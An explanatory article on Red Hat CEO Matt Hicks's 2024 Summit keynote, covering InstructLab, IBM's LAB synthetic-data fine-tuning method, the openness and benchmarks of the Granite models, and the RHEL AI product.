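# Matt Hicks's Red Hat Summit 2024 keynote: RHEL AI, InstructLab and Granite

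## What did Matt Hicks announce and argue at Red Hat Summit 2024?

Red Hat Summit is the annual conference of Red Hat, an American software company that IBM owns. The 2024 edition ran from 6 to 9 May in Denver and drew about 6,000 people, according to Forrester's *AI, Platforms, And Big Promises* (2024). Red Hat's president and chief executive, Matt Hicks, gave the opening keynote on 7 May, on open-source software and artificial intelligence. He argued that people with no background in data science should be able to help build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and he presented a new project called InstructLab as the way to do it. Alongside InstructLab, IBM's Granite language models came out under an open-source licence, and Red Hat introduced Red Hat Enterprise Linux AI (RHEL AI), a commercial product that packages the models with InstructLab's tools.

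### Red Hat and its business

Open-source software carries a licence that lets anyone read, use, change and share its code. Companies and volunteers usually develop it together in a shared public version, called the "upstream". A contributor submits a change as a pull request, which the project's maintainers review and accept or reject. Red Hat makes its money by testing and packaging upstream code and charging businesses a subscription for fixes, long-term maintenance and technical support. Its main product, Red Hat Enterprise Linux (RHEL), is a version of the Linux operating system.

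IBM completed its purchase of Red Hat in July 2019 for about $34 billion. It promised to run Red Hat as a distinct unit and preserve its independence and neutrality. Hicks became Red Hat's chief executive three years later. He had started as a Linux administrator, helped found the team behind OpenShift, Red Hat's platform for running applications across many machines, and then run product engineering.

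Red Hat had hurt its reputation for openness in mid-2023, the year before the speech, by limiting access to RHEL's source code to its customers. It wanted to stop other firms from rebuilding the product without adding anything to it. In Computer Weekly's *Red Hat CEO on AI moves and source code kerfuffle*, Hicks conceded that some communities felt Red Hat had taken something away from them, but maintained that the company still released everything it made as open source.

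### Training a model, and what "open" means

A language model consists mostly of parameters, billions of numbers that training adjusts. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. The result is a foundation model, a broad model that others can adapt. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. A bank that wants a model to cover its products would fine-tune an existing one instead of pre-training its own.

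An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, whatever its licence says and whether or not its maker has disclosed the training data. People disagree about what counts as the "source" of an open-source model, because nobody can read and edit a few billion parameters line by line as a programmer can with source code. At a minimum, "open-source model" means a model under a recognised open-source licence. Stricter definitions also require the maker to publish, or at least describe, the training data and code. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, was still working on one for AI in late 2023, with Red Hat's help (All Things Open, 2023).

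About two weeks after the summit, Hicks and Ruchir Puri, chief scientist of IBM Research, gave the analyst firm RedMonk an interview, *The Intersection of Open Source and AI*. Puri said that a model is truly open if it carries a well-known licence that its maker does not own, such as Apache 2.0. A model released under a company's own "boutique license" does not qualify, even if the company calls it open. By that test, Meta's Llama, released under Meta's own terms, would be only an open-weight model.

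### How the three announcements fit together

Hicks announced InstructLab and the Granite release. Ashesh Badani, Red Hat's chief product officer, then came on stage to introduce RHEL AI, according to Yeamans's *Red Hat Summit Keynote* (2024).

In its press release of 7 May, Red Hat (2024) described Granite, the shared base, as a family of English-language and code models from IBM Research. InstructLab already included a Granite model with seven billion parameters, and support for the code models was to follow. People contribute through InstructLab by submitting short pieces of text, which the project turns into training data for Granite using a method IBM Research devised. The product, RHEL AI, combines Granite, a supported version of InstructLab and the operating system in a single image that a company can start up on its own servers. At first it was available only as a developer preview.

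The arrangement resembles how Red Hat sells Linux. A public project improves the common version, and Red Hat sells a tested copy with support. On the day of the speech, Hicks told SiliconANGLE that the machines were different but it was "the exact same playbook" (*CEO Matt Hicks reveals Red Hat’s vision for democratizing AI development*, 2024).

### The argument of the speech

Hicks began by saying that, over the past year, much smaller models had begun to match what only trillion-parameter models could do before, and that work that had needed exotic hardware now ran on a laptop. He also said that training techniques that once cost hundreds of millions of dollars now cost a few thousand. CRN's *Red Hat CEO Hicks* (2024), which printed the longest excerpts from the speech, gives no example for either figure. The comparison is most plausible if the few thousand dollars pay for fine-tuning,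 since anyone who fine-tunes a released model doesn't have to pay for the expensive pre-training.

Hicks credited open source and academia with the change. Twenty years ago, by his rule of thumb, an academic breakthrough took "10 years to never" to reach mainstream software, because academia and the software industry moved at such different speeds. Then researchers began to publish working code with their papers. Now, he said, it felt as if a breakthrough became a model within a week, and someone in India could build on an MIT discovery the next day.

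He then predicted that no single vendor would build AI, that it would not revolve around one "monolithic model", that people would be able to run it anywhere, and that it would be based on open source. He called this a safe prediction. (CRN's text has "safe production", but Channel Futures' *Red Hat Summit* (2024) has "safe prediction", as does a slide in *InstructLab* (2024), which Løvborg, a Red Hat sales manager, used at a later company event in Copenhagen.) The first half was safe, since several companies already offered competing models in May 2024. The claim about open source was much bolder but also vague, since AI could be "based on open source" because the models are open, or merely because closed models run on Linux.

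Hicks then gave a short history of open models. Meta had made Llama available, which he called a "tectonic shift". The French company Mistral had gone further by releasing a model under the Apache licence, with no restrictions on use. Hugging Face had given people one place to share models and data sets. Hicks said Red Hat would add the "next link in this chain", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Red Hat outlines a vision for evolving AI models with open-source communities* (2024).

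Hicks thought the link was needed because all this had made models open to use but had not solved the problem of contributing to them. Anyone could download a model and fine-tune it, but could not really combine the result with the work of the person in the next seat. Computer Weekly's *Red Hat eyes AI workloads in platform moves* reports the same passage. Two programmers who change different parts of a program can merge their changes because each change is a few readable lines, but two people who fine-tune the same model end up with two large sets of numbers and no equally routine way to merge them. In a post for Red Hat, Badani called such a privately tuned copy a "dead-end" to which nobody else can contribute. InstructLab avoids this problem by having contributors pool their text before training, so that one training run produces one model from all of it.

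Hicks also complained that fine-tuning Mistral's or Meta's models required a background in data science. With InstructLab, users instead supply knowledge, which the model has to memorise, and skills, which are what it should be able to do with that knowledge. For example, a company might supply its past support cases as knowledge and teach the model to handle a complaint as a good service agent would. Hicks also paired quarterly results with spotting anomalies, and marketing copy with writing a website in the house style. He said a handful of examples would be enough to teach a skill, but acknowledged that the technique would not solve every problem with AI.

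He ended this part of the speech by offering to have Red Hat train the models, because the graphics processors needed for training were hard to get. Granite would be the upstream for contributions made in "InstructCloud", as CRN reported it. Hicks must have meant InstructLab, since none of the announced products was called InstructCloud. Red Hat would put the knowledge and skills people contributed into a foundation model "for you and for the world", and do so "in days, not months".

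### Four promises in one word

The usual summary of all this is that Red Hat wanted to "democratize" AI. CRN used the word in a heading, and Red Hat (2024), in the article that launched InstructLab, gave it as the project's aim. CRN's excerpts do not have Hicks saying it on stage. It is too loose a word to check against events, but the speech and the launch material contain four promises that one can check:

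1. Contributors need no training in data science. Hicks said "anyone, not just data scientists". The launch article asked for "minimal technical experience" and invited contributions on anything from Beyoncé to professional law. Minimal is more than none, however: a contributor had to fill in a question-and-answer template in YAML, a plain-text format that programmers use for settings, and send it in as a pull request.
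2. Contributors need little data and little computing power. Five examples would do where 5,000 had been necessary, and the tools would run on a laptop. Hicks was careful about the laptop when he spoke to SiliconANGLE. It would let people see whether a skill "sticks" before they spent half a million dollars on a machine. *Red Hat unveils RHEL AI and InstructLab to democratize enterprise AI* (2024), a report by the news site VentureBeat, likewise describes the laptop as a first step, with servers for models of higher quality.
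3. Red Hat merges contributions into a shared public model within days. The deadline rests on CRN's transcript. The launch article spoke only of "regular builds", and Løvborg's slides of a model released "periodically".
4. The base model is open. ITPro's *We’ll meet you at any stage of your AI journey* has Hicks promising open licensing, open data and open contributions, which is more than a licence alone would give.

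The third promise, the shared model, matters most to the argument because Hicks said nobody had achieved it. By his account, cheap fine-tuning and open models already existed in some form.

### The reasons Hicks gave elsewhere

In a post that Red Hat published for the summit, Hicks began with a manager who wants tens or thousands of copies of an expert in some unusual part of the company's business. He argued that if a model could absorb what the expert knows, new staff would learn faster, other teams could build on that knowledge, and the expert could take a holiday without being called. Hicks had raised this idea with Red Hat's own staff before the company saw it as a potential product for customers.

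The story is a good reason to make fine-tuning easy but not to have a public model, because a company could do everything in it privately, and the keynote promised customers that they could keep their data private. Hicks made the case for sharing in the RedMonk interview, where he said that, unlike ordinary software, AI needs a lot of computing, and that for public contributions "we will take the compute intensive part". A contributor would supply text, and Red Hat would pay for the training. This removes the main obstacle for contributors, but the shared model would then depend on Red Hat's willingness to keep paying.

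Hicks still expected many companies to start privately. He thought an incentive similar to search engine optimisation might lead them to contribute publicly. A start-up with a new programming tool could keep its knowledge to itself, or contribute some of it so that future models would teach developers about the tool. This motive is plausible, but the project's reviewers would have to filter out some advertising.

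Hicks also gave a reason that concerned workers more than companies. He told RedMonk that many people were trying to work out whether they served the tool or the tool served them. In his view, people who cannot change or train a model feed it questions while it learns from them, and their expertise "slowly evaporates". If they can train it on their own data and terms, they can use it to amplify their work. He tied this to his preference for small models. He said they would never match a trillion-parameter model out of the box, but that this stops mattering once people can train them for their own use.

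### The change from 2023

A year earlier, Hicks had said that Red Hat did not plan to get into AI models, according to TechTarget's *IBM throws its Red Hat into open source AI ring* (2024). At the 2023 summit in Boston, he declared a "moment of AI" and said that the technology was passing from the few to the many, as CRN's *Red Hat CEO Keynote* (2023) reported. He offered a platform for training and running other people's models, and an assistant, built with IBM, for writing automation scripts.

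When reporters in Denver asked about the reversal, Chris Wright, the chief technology officer, said the context had been "quite different". He said the industry had rallied around proprietary models, which Red Hat does not sell, but had since become more open. He added that Red Hat was still not developing its own models and was supporting IBM Research's.

Wright's explanation fits the history Hicks told on stage, but Hicks gave a different reason in his 2023 interview with Computer Weekly. He said Red Hat stayed out of models so that it could remain a neutral platform and "a natural partner with everybody". He also said that Hugging Face already hosted plenty of open-source models. More openness in the industry does not resolve a concern about neutrality, and a product built around the parent company's models would seem to increase it. Red Hat responded in 2024 that its platforms would run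 other models too. Badani told reporters that these could include customers' proprietary models, and Hicks stressed that the company remained neutral between hardware makers.

### AI risk in the speech

CRN's excerpts include nothing on AI safety or catastrophic risk. Hicks acknowledged that some in the audience were "still skeptical" about AI but didn't say what they doubted. He responded that the technology was not going away.

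The word "alignment" appears throughout the InstructLab material. Red Hat's launch article defines it as making a model's answers accurate, unbiased and consistent with the values and goals of its users and creators. In practice, InstructLab's "alignment tuning" means training a model to follow instructions and give the answers people want. The term does not refer here to the wider problem of keeping advanced AI systems safe, which is how readers may know it from debates about AI safety.

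When Hicks did discuss risk, in SiliconANGLE's *Exploring the fusion of AI, open source and DevOps* (2023), he talked about copyright, licences, attribution and knowing where training data came from. By August 2026, still Red Hat's chief executive, he was discussing security instead. He told Millward (2026), in *Red Hat CEO Matt Hicks*, that the speed at which AI agents expose flaws in open-source code would be good for open source in the end, because it forces developers to adopt better habits.

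## How does InstructLab train a model from a few examples?

Fine-tuning a language model normally takes thousands of examples, but an InstructLab contributor supplies only about five. A second, larger model generates the rest. InstructLab takes this approach from LAB (Large-scale Alignment for chatBots), a method IBM researchers published in March 2024, two months before the keynote.

Sudalairaj, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2024), in *LAB*, wanted cheaper data for instruction tuning, the stage in which a pre-trained model learns to carry out requests instead of just continuing a text. Developers mainly got such data by paying people to write it, as Meta did for tens of thousands of Llama 2 examples, or by having a stronger model write it, usually OpenAI's GPT-4. But the makers of proprietary models typically forbid customers to use those models to improve others. LAB's teacher, the model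 that writes its training data, is Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Mistral.

### The taxonomy

LAB files its examples in a taxonomy, a tree of folders that divides into ever narrower topics and tasks. The tree has three main branches:

- Knowledge holds source documents, sorted by type (textbooks, technical manuals) and then by field, with sample questions about them.
- Foundational skills are mathematics, coding, reasoning and linguistic ability. The IBM team filled this branch from public data sets.
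- Compositional skills combine knowledge with foundational skills. One example is a company-wide email about last quarter's performance, for which a model has to understand revenue and profit, do some arithmetic and write formally.

InstructLab's contributors add to the knowledge and compositional branches, which Hicks called simply knowledge and skills.

Each branch ends in leaves, each a single narrow task with a few hand-written examples. When the teacher writes new examples for a task, LAB shows it examples from that leaf alone. Earlier methods such as Self-Instruct drew examples at random from the whole pool, so one prompt might contain a rhyme, a tax question and a database query. Sudalairaj and colleagues argue that such a mixture gives the teacher no particular task to imitate, so it defaults to the kinds of question it writes most readily. Going through the tree leaf by leaf means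 that the teacher also writes examples for unusual tasks. The reasoning is sensible, but they support it with a diagram and report no experiment comparing the two sampling methods.

### How the teacher writes and checks the data

For skills, Mixtral works through four stages, each with its own prompt:

1. It writes new questions in the style of the leaf's examples. The prompt asks for variety and for accurate, inoffensive content.
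2. It filters the questions and discards any that are off topic, potentially harmful or beyond what a language model can answer.
3. It answers the questions that remain, using one prompt for precise subjects such as science and another for creative work such as role-play.
4. It grades each question-and-answer pair from 1 to 3. A 1 means that the answer is wrong, irrelevant, unsafe or incomplete, a 2 that it is correct but brief, and a 3 that it is correct and fully explained. LAB then drops the poor pairs.

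For knowledge, LAB gives Mixtral the source documents as well as the sample questions, because a teacher model can't write reliable questions about a subject it has never learned. Mixtral writes questions and answers from the documents, then checks that each answer is faithful to them. David Cox, vice president for AI models at IBM Research, concluded that "you don't need some all-powerful teacher model", according to BigDATAwire's *IBM Patents a Faster Method to Train LLMs for Enterprises* (2024).

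Cox's conclusion holds better for facts than for skills. No document contains the answers to a new reasoning problem, so the teacher model has to be able to solve it, and it also grades its own answers.

### Two phases of training

The student model learns knowledge first, from short answers and then from long ones together with the foundational skills. It learns compositional skills last, in a separate phase.

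Training in stages risks catastrophic forgetting. New material changes the same parameters that store the old, so a model learning to write emails may lose some of what it learned about history. LAB counters this with replay, mixing earlier data into later training. The second knowledge step replays the short answers from the first, and the skills phase replays data from both knowledge steps.

The team saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training and carried the best one forward. They chose it using MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, in the knowledge phase and MT-Bench, which scores short conversations out of ten, in the skills phase.

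### An example: anomalies in quarterly results

In the keynote, Hicks suggested teaching a model to find anomalies in quarterly results. To do this, a finance team might write five examples, each with a small table, a question and an answer. One table might list revenue by region, with a question about which figure looks out of line. The answer would be northern sales, which rose 31% while every other region grew by 3% to 5%. (The figures in this paragraph and the next two are illustrative, except for InstructLab's own limits and defaults.)

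The contributor puts the examples in a text file called qna.yaml, along with a description of the skill and their user name. InstructLab's contributor guide required at least five question-and-answer pairs, at most about 2,300 words, and a second file listing sources. The contributor puts both files in a folder of the taxonomy, perhaps next to the existing folder for table analysis.

Mixtral then writes 6,000 questions on the same pattern. It discards 700 because their tables don't contain enough information, answers the other 5,300 and rejects 300 of its own answers as wrong or incomplete. The student trains on the remaining 5,000 pairs, mixed with replayed knowledge data. But if Mixtral overlooks an anomaly when answering a question, it may overlook it again when grading the answer. In its guide to the RHEL AI developer preview, Red Hat recommended reading through the generated data before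 training, which could take a finance team much longer than writing five examples.

Hicks also wanted to add the quarterly results themselves as knowledge, which fits the format less well. A knowledge contribution needs source documents as well as the five pairs, and the contributor has to store them in a Git repository, the kind of archive programmers use for code. According to InstructLab's guide, contributors were to leave out tables, and any images would be ignored, which excludes much of a typical quarterly report. At first, InstructLab accepted only Wikipedia text for the shared model, with a cap of 50 contributions.

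### The 2024 results

For the original experiment, Mixtral produced 1.2 million samples, about 617,000 for knowledge and 588,000 for skills. The IBM team trained two models on these samples, Merlinite-7B and Labradorite-13B, and compared each with other models built on the same base model. Scores for MMLU and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, are percentages.

| Model | Base model | Source of tuning data | MT-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K |
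|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merlinite-7B (LAB) | Mistral-7B | Mixtral | 7.66 | 64.88 | 44.58 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | Mistral-7B | GPT-4 | 7.34 | 61.07 | 34.04 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Mistral-7B | Public data sets | 6.84 | 60.37 | 41.85 |
| Labradorite-13B (LAB) | Llama 2 13B | Mixtral | 7.23 | 58.89 | 40.11 |
| WizardLM-13B | Llama 2 13B | GPT-4 | 7.20 | 54.83 | 43.75 |
| Orca-2 | Llama 2 13B | GPT-4 | 6.15 | 60.37 | 48.22 |
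| Llama-2-13B-chat | Llama 2 13B | Human annotators | 6.65 | 54.58 | 34.80 |

Merlinite's result is better than Labradorite's. Labradorite led WizardLM on MT-Bench by only 0.03, too little to mean much, and it trailed Orca-2 on MMLU and, by a wide margin, on GSM8K.

The MMLU and MT-Bench scores probably overstate LAB's performance a little, because the team used those tests to pick its checkpoints. On the four tests it didn't use for this, Merlinite roughly matched its rivals on three, which cover science questions and common sense, and beat them on GSM8K. So at this size, an open-weight model could work about as well as GPT-4 as a teacher, which was a useful finding in early 2024.

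### Five examples in place of 5,000

On stage, Hicks compared five examples with 5,000. Sudalairaj and colleagues never make that comparison, and they don't train one model from a handful of examples and another on thousands of human-written ones for the same skill. They ask for one to three examples per leaf; the minimum of five is InstructLab's own. The closest figure in their paper is the tens of thousands of examples for Llama 2, but that data had to cover everything a chatbot does.

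The figure of 5,000 matches the developer preview, whose data-generation command produced 5,000 instructions by default. A model given five examples therefore still trains on thousands, but people write only the five. Hicks's comparison is reasonable as a description of human effort, but no test supports it as a claim about quality. The LAB experiment doesn't show that 5,000 examples written by Mixtral teach a skill as well as 5,000 written by experts.

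### What the training costs, and who pays

The drop in cost that Hicks described, from hundreds of millions of dollars to a few thousand, makes sense if the smaller sum pays only for fine-tuning. LAB is a fine-tuning method, and its cost excludes pre-training, which takes thousands of graphics processors months, according to the LAB paper.

A few thousand dollars is about right for LAB itself. Red Hat estimated that one GPU processes about 250 training samples a minute. In a later experiment, reported in *Unveiling the Secret Recipe*, Pareja, Nayak and colleagues (2024) needed about 8 million samples, counting repeats, to bring a seven-billion-parameter Granite model to its best MT-Bench score with LAB's method. At Red Hat's estimated speed, that would take about 540 GPU-hours and cost about $2,150, assuming a price of $4 an hour. This rough estimate excludes the cost of running the teacher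 model, any failed runs and Granite's pre-training.

Contributors did not pay to retrain the shared model. IBM donated and maintained the machines, and according to InstructLab's guide, the project intended to retrain the model at least weekly.

A company that wanted to keep its examples private needed its own hardware. The developer preview required at least 320 GB of GPU memory, such as four GPUs with 80 GB each. Red Hat later listed configurations with two such GPUs for the full process of generating data, training and evaluation. Training on a recommended server took about an hour with a cut-down taxonomy and no more than five additions to it. The laptop tools used compressed models.

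### Does the order of training matter?

Sudalairaj and colleagues reported that teaching knowledge before compositional skills gave significantly better results, but they gave no scores for the comparison. In late 2024, Pareja and colleagues, who included five of the six LAB authors, made the comparison by training Granite 7B once in phases and once on all the data together.

Training on everything together scored almost the same as training in phases, with 53% against 52% on MMLU and 6.77 against 6.76 on MT-Bench. It also reached its best MMLU score after 3.7 million samples instead of 7.9 million. The team ran each experiment only once, with models of three to seven billion parameters, so the small differences in score mean little. The reduction in samples is more convincing, since it appeared at both of the batch sizes they compared (the number of examples a model processes before each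 adjustment of its parameters). They recommended dropping the phases, which were half of what LAB had offered as new.

The evidence better supports another part of the recipe, LAB's unusually large batches of 3,840 examples. Cutting the batches to 128 examples lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.77 to 6.41.

Granite's score of 6.77 is also well below the 7.66 that Merlinite had reached with the same kind of data. Much of Merlinite's strength probably came from its underlying Mistral model, which matters because Red Hat built its product around Granite.

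### Training compared with retrieval

Companies can also use retrieval-augmented generation to have a chatbot answer questions about their documents. When someone asks a question, the system searches the documents and gives the model the most relevant passages along with the question. The model's parameters stay the same, so if a figure changes, someone can replace the document and the next answer can use the new one. LAB puts the facts into the parameters, so the model doesn't need a search but has to be retrained when the facts change.

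Early comparisons favoured retrieval for adding facts. *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (2025) cites one study in which retrieval beat training on paraphrased text, and another in which a model learned only a limited amount from question-and-answer pairs about recent news.

Researchers have since made training more competitive, mostly by using far more synthetic text. None of the following experiments tested LAB itself, but they all address the same problem of teaching a model the contents of a small collection of documents:

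- Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPA*, worked with short passages from Wikipedia. With five synthetic texts per passage, a model later answered 58.2% of questions correctly without seeing the passages. With 27 it answered 70.7%. They went on to as many as 3,200 per passage.
- In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), synthetic text raised a model's accuracy from 39.5% to 56.2%, which was more than 80% of the improvement that retrieval gave.
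- Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, found that existing recipes levelled off below retrieval even with hundreds of millions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Training on a mixture of synthetic questions and rewritten documents beat retrieval in five of six settings, by an average of 2.6% across all six.

The result from Han and colleagues is directly relevant to the 2024 version of LAB, which turned documents into questions and answers. Their explanation is that questions mainly teach a model how to recall facts, while rewritten documents mainly teach the facts. Questions about medical records even helped a model learn a set of short stories.

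In their experiments, a model with 14 billion parameters needed about 100 times as much synthetic text as original text to match retrieval, and one with 1.7 billion needed about 800 times as much. For a document of 6,000 tokens, assuming 200 tokens per synthetic example, that is roughly 3,000 examples for the larger model and 24,000 for the smaller. The preview's default of 5,000 might therefore be enough for a document or two, but not for a company's archive. Five hand-written questions can show the teacher model what to ask, but more source material still requires more training.

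Retrieval and training also work together. Han and colleagues got a 9.1% improvement over retrieval alone when they added retrieval to their trained models. In November 2024, *RHEL AI in action* (Shah, 2024) described Red Hat's use of retrieval, LAB and both together on data from its managed cloud services. In Han and colleagues' tests, training alone beat retrieval in every setting except one, a test on financial documents with one of their two models. For Hicks's quarterly results, the practical choice would be to train the model to recognise an anomaly and keep the figures in a searchable store, where the finance team can replace them every three months.

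## How open were the Granite models, and what did RHEL AI sell?

In the weeks before the keynote, IBM released two kinds of Granite model under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the work. One was a family of code models for writing and repairing programs. The other was the English model with seven billion parameters that InstructLab's contributors were supposed to improve. In his summit post for Red Hat, Hicks wrote that the release went a step further than Meta and Mistral had gone, because it opened the licence and also "the weights and data sources". (Weights are a model's parameters.)

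### The code models

The code models came in four sizes, with 3, 8, 20 and 34 billion parameters, and IBM trained them on 116 programming languages. According to *Granite Code Models* (Mishra, Stallone and colleagues, 2024), the code came from two public collections, GitHub Code Clean and StarCoderData, and from other public GitHub repositories. IBM kept only files from repositories with permissive licences, then filtered out near-duplicates, abusive language and malware, and masked personal details such as passwords. Each model trained on 3.5 to 4.5 trillion tokens. The last 500 billion were 80% code and 20% ordinary text, including web pages, mathematics and academic papers.

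The team built the largest model from a partly trained 20-billion-parameter model instead of starting from scratch. They copied the 52-layer model, removed the last eight layers from the original and the first eight from the copy, and stacked the remaining layers into an 88-layer model, which they then trained further.

They were also careful about the data for instruction tuning. Like the LAB team, they used no examples written by OpenAI's models. They also removed two parts of a public mathematics collection because the licences were unknown or non-commercial.

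IBM ran its own tests, using the same scripts for every model. The table shows the percentage of short programming exercises that each model solved on the first attempt, averaged over six languages.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 8B | 43.5 | 49.6 |
| CodeGemma 7B | 41.5 | 41.6 |
| Code Llama 7B | 31.2 | 37.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29.0 | 36.9 |
| Granite 34B | 49.1 | 54.8 |
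| Code Llama 34B | 43.3 | 41.3 |
| Code Llama 70B | 52.8 | 58.9 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 50.8 | 64.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 41.9 | 65.5 |

(The base score for Llama 3 70B is unreliable, since the team could not get sensible Python results from it.)

These were good results for spring 2024, especially for the 8B model. Its lead over Google's CodeGemma grew from 2 points to almost 12 when the tests also covered fixing and explaining code. But Mishra and colleagues overstate their case in places. They write that Granite outperformed much larger general-purpose models, including Mixtral and Llama 3, but after instruction tuning, the largest versions of both beat Granite 34B by 10 points or more. They also write that their 3B model surpassed Code Llama 34B, but by their own figures the 3B model averaged 39.6 and Code Llama 34B averaged 41.3.

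### The English model

Granite 7B was more modest. IBM copied the design of Meta's Llama 2 7B, which was ten months old at the time of the keynote, and trained its own model from scratch on two trillion tokens. According to the model card reproduced in Hugging Face's *granite-7b-base GGUF Models*, Granite scored 50% on MMLU against Llama 2's 47%, but did slightly worse on most of the other tests.

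The version tuned for InstructLab, Granite-7b-lab, scored 51.9% on MMLU, according to IBM's *Model Card for Granite-7b-lab*. That was 13 points below Merlinite, which IBM had built on a Mistral model. Mistral's model carried the same Apache licence, so Granite's main advantage was the information available about its data. The card also warns that, despite its "alignment tuning", Granite-7b-lab "has not undergone any safety alignment".

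### What IBM opened

Hicks's statement covers several things that a developer can release separately. The table shows how far IBM went with each one in 2024.

| | Code models | Granite 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |
| Weights | Downloadable | Downloadable |
| Names of datasets | Main ones named, some only described | All nine named, with proportions |
| The datasets | Many of the originals public, IBM's filtered version not | Links to eight public originals, IBM's selection not public |
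| Training code | Settings published; IBM used its own version of Nvidia's Megatron-LM | Published |

He was right about the licence and the weights, although Meta and Mistral had already released weights for their models. He was also right about "data sources" if the phrase means the names of the places the data came from.

For Granite 7B, IBM named nine sources and the share of training data that each supplied. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplied 77%, code 5.5%, US patents 5%, and Wikipedia and its sister projects 2%. Another 5% came from Webhose, a company that sells web content, and IBM gave no link to that data. Nobody could rebuild the training data from this list. The Common Crawl link leads to the whole archive, and the model card doesn't explain which pages IBM kept.

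Mishra and colleagues describe the code models' filters in enough detail to imitate, down to the rule that drops files with fewer than 25% alphabetic characters. But they don't list the "additional public code repositories", and they call the text datasets they name "representative". Someone trying to reproduce the code models would therefore lack a complete list of the training data. Granite 7B has such a list, but not a full description of the method.

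The training code for Granite 7B was a real contribution. IBM Research's *Maximizing training throughput using PyTorch FSDP* describes the run, and PyTorch's *Maximizing training throughput* identifies the resulting model as Granite 7B. The engineers published their code and a frank account of what went wrong. Over the New Year, for example, the disk filled up and the run stopped saving its progress, so they had to restart from a copy saved at 1.5 trillion tokens. But they trained on "an internal dataset", and few outsiders could have afforded to repeat the run anyway. At the reported speed, two trillion tokens take about 150,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $600,000 at the $4 an hour assumed above for fine-tuning.

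So the Granite models did not come with "open data" in any strong sense, though Hicks had promised it to reporters in Denver. IBM later confirmed this in the *IBM Transparency Report*, published by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. The company said it doesn't distribute training data to the public because it has to respect the licences on the data it acquired.

### Comparison with Meta, Mistral and the official definition

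Meta's licence for Llama 3 was more restrictive than Apache 2.0. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission, and nobody could use Llama's output to improve other language models. The second rule would have prevented InstructLab from using Llama 3 as the teacher model for Granite. Mistral's early models had no such restrictions. NVIDIA's *mistralai / mixtral-8x7b-instruct* describes Mixtral as an open-weight model with a permissive licence.

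Hicks could therefore claim an advantage over Meta on the licence and over both companies on data, since neither published a comparable list for its current models. Meta had published one in its 2023 paper on the first Llama, and IBM chose the proportions of Granite 7B's training data to match it.

The Open Source Initiative finished its definition of open-source AI in October 2024. The definition requires the parameters, the code for training and running the model, and a full description of the training data, but not a copy of the data. The developer must list all publicly available data and all data obtainable from third parties, and say where to get each. Stanford's assessors use these two requirements in their scoring.

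Granite 7B came close to meeting this standard. IBM had published the weights, the code and a list of sources, and the main thing missing was an account of how it had selected the data. The code models fell further short because of the unnamed repositories and IBM's in-house version of the training software. Both were more open than Mixtral or Llama 3, but probably neither fully met the definition.

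### Stanford's transparency scores

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford's centre runs with other universities, scores companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. IBM scored 64 in the May 2024 edition, according to Nemko Digital's *The transparency divergence in AI*. The score was for Granite 13B, an older model than the ones Hicks was presenting. Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024) gave IBM credit for naming 20 data sources but none for outside access to the data, and found the data's copyright and licence status unclear.

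In December 2025, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave IBM 95, the highest score in the index's three editions. The average was about 41. Meanwhile, Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, according to AlgeriaTech News' *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque*. The questions changed between editions, so the size of IBM's rise means little, but its lead over the other companies in 2025 is solid evidence that it took disclosure seriously. IBM even disclosed that Granite 3 8B had cost an estimated $10 million to build, including $2 million for the final pre-training run.

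But the index measures disclosure, and a company can disclose a lot about a closed model. Writer, whose flagship model was not open, finished in the top three, while DeepSeek and Alibaba scored 32 and 26 despite releasing their models' weights. The case for giving IBM the point for outside access to its data was also weak, because the only parties with access were its subsidiary, Red Hat, and Schellman, an auditing firm that was certifying its processes.

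The 2025 score is for Granite 3.3, a later generation than the models in the keynote. By then IBM had published a recipe for recreating its filtered version of Common Crawl, which addresses the largest gap in the 2024 release.

### What a RHEL AI customer paid for

Because the models and InstructLab were free, Red Hat sold RHEL AI partly on convenience. The single image also included the software needed to use a server's graphics processors. In the launch announcement, Red Hat promised versions of that software for Nvidia, AMD and Intel chips, along with round-the-clock support.

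The other part was legal protection. Red Hat "indemnified" the Granite models, meaning it promised to cover certain costs if someone sued a customer over them. When asked in Denver whether this included prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model reads, Red Hat officials said they would follow IBM's policy for its Watsonx platform. TechTarget reported that IBM had described that policy as protection against copyright and other intellectual property claims, but found the extent of the cover still unclear. By IBM's description, a bank would have help if a publisher sued it over Granite's training data, but not if its chatbot leaked an account number.

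Even so, a copyright indemnity was worth having. Customers couldn't tell from a list of sources whether IBM had the right to use each web page in Common Crawl, and few could investigate this themselves. With an indemnity they didn't need to, because Red Hat took on the risk. IBM's care over licences presumably made that risk easier for Red Hat to accept.

The promise of access for everyone fits the product less well. Badani wrote in his post for Red Hat that AI should not be limited to organisations that can afford "massive GPU farms or brigades of data scientists". The example configuration for the developer preview had only four data-centre GPUs, but at $4 an hour each, running them continuously would cost about $11,700 a month, before the subscription. Red Hat gave no subscription price when it announced general availability. Individuals still had the free laptop tools, but the product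 was for companies that already bought servers.

### From customising models to running them

RHEL AI became generally available in September 2024, four months after the preview. Customers could install it on their own machines or use their subscription on Amazon's or IBM's cloud. Microsoft's and Google's clouds were added later.

RHEL AI 1.3, released in late 2024, replaced the original English model with Granite 3.0 8B. IBM had trained it on 12 trillion tokens, six times as many as Granite 7B, according to IBM's *Granite-3.0-8B-Base* (2024). Red Hat also added Docling, an IBM tool that converts PDFs into the plain text format InstructLab needs, which saved companies the tedious work of converting their reports and manuals themselves.

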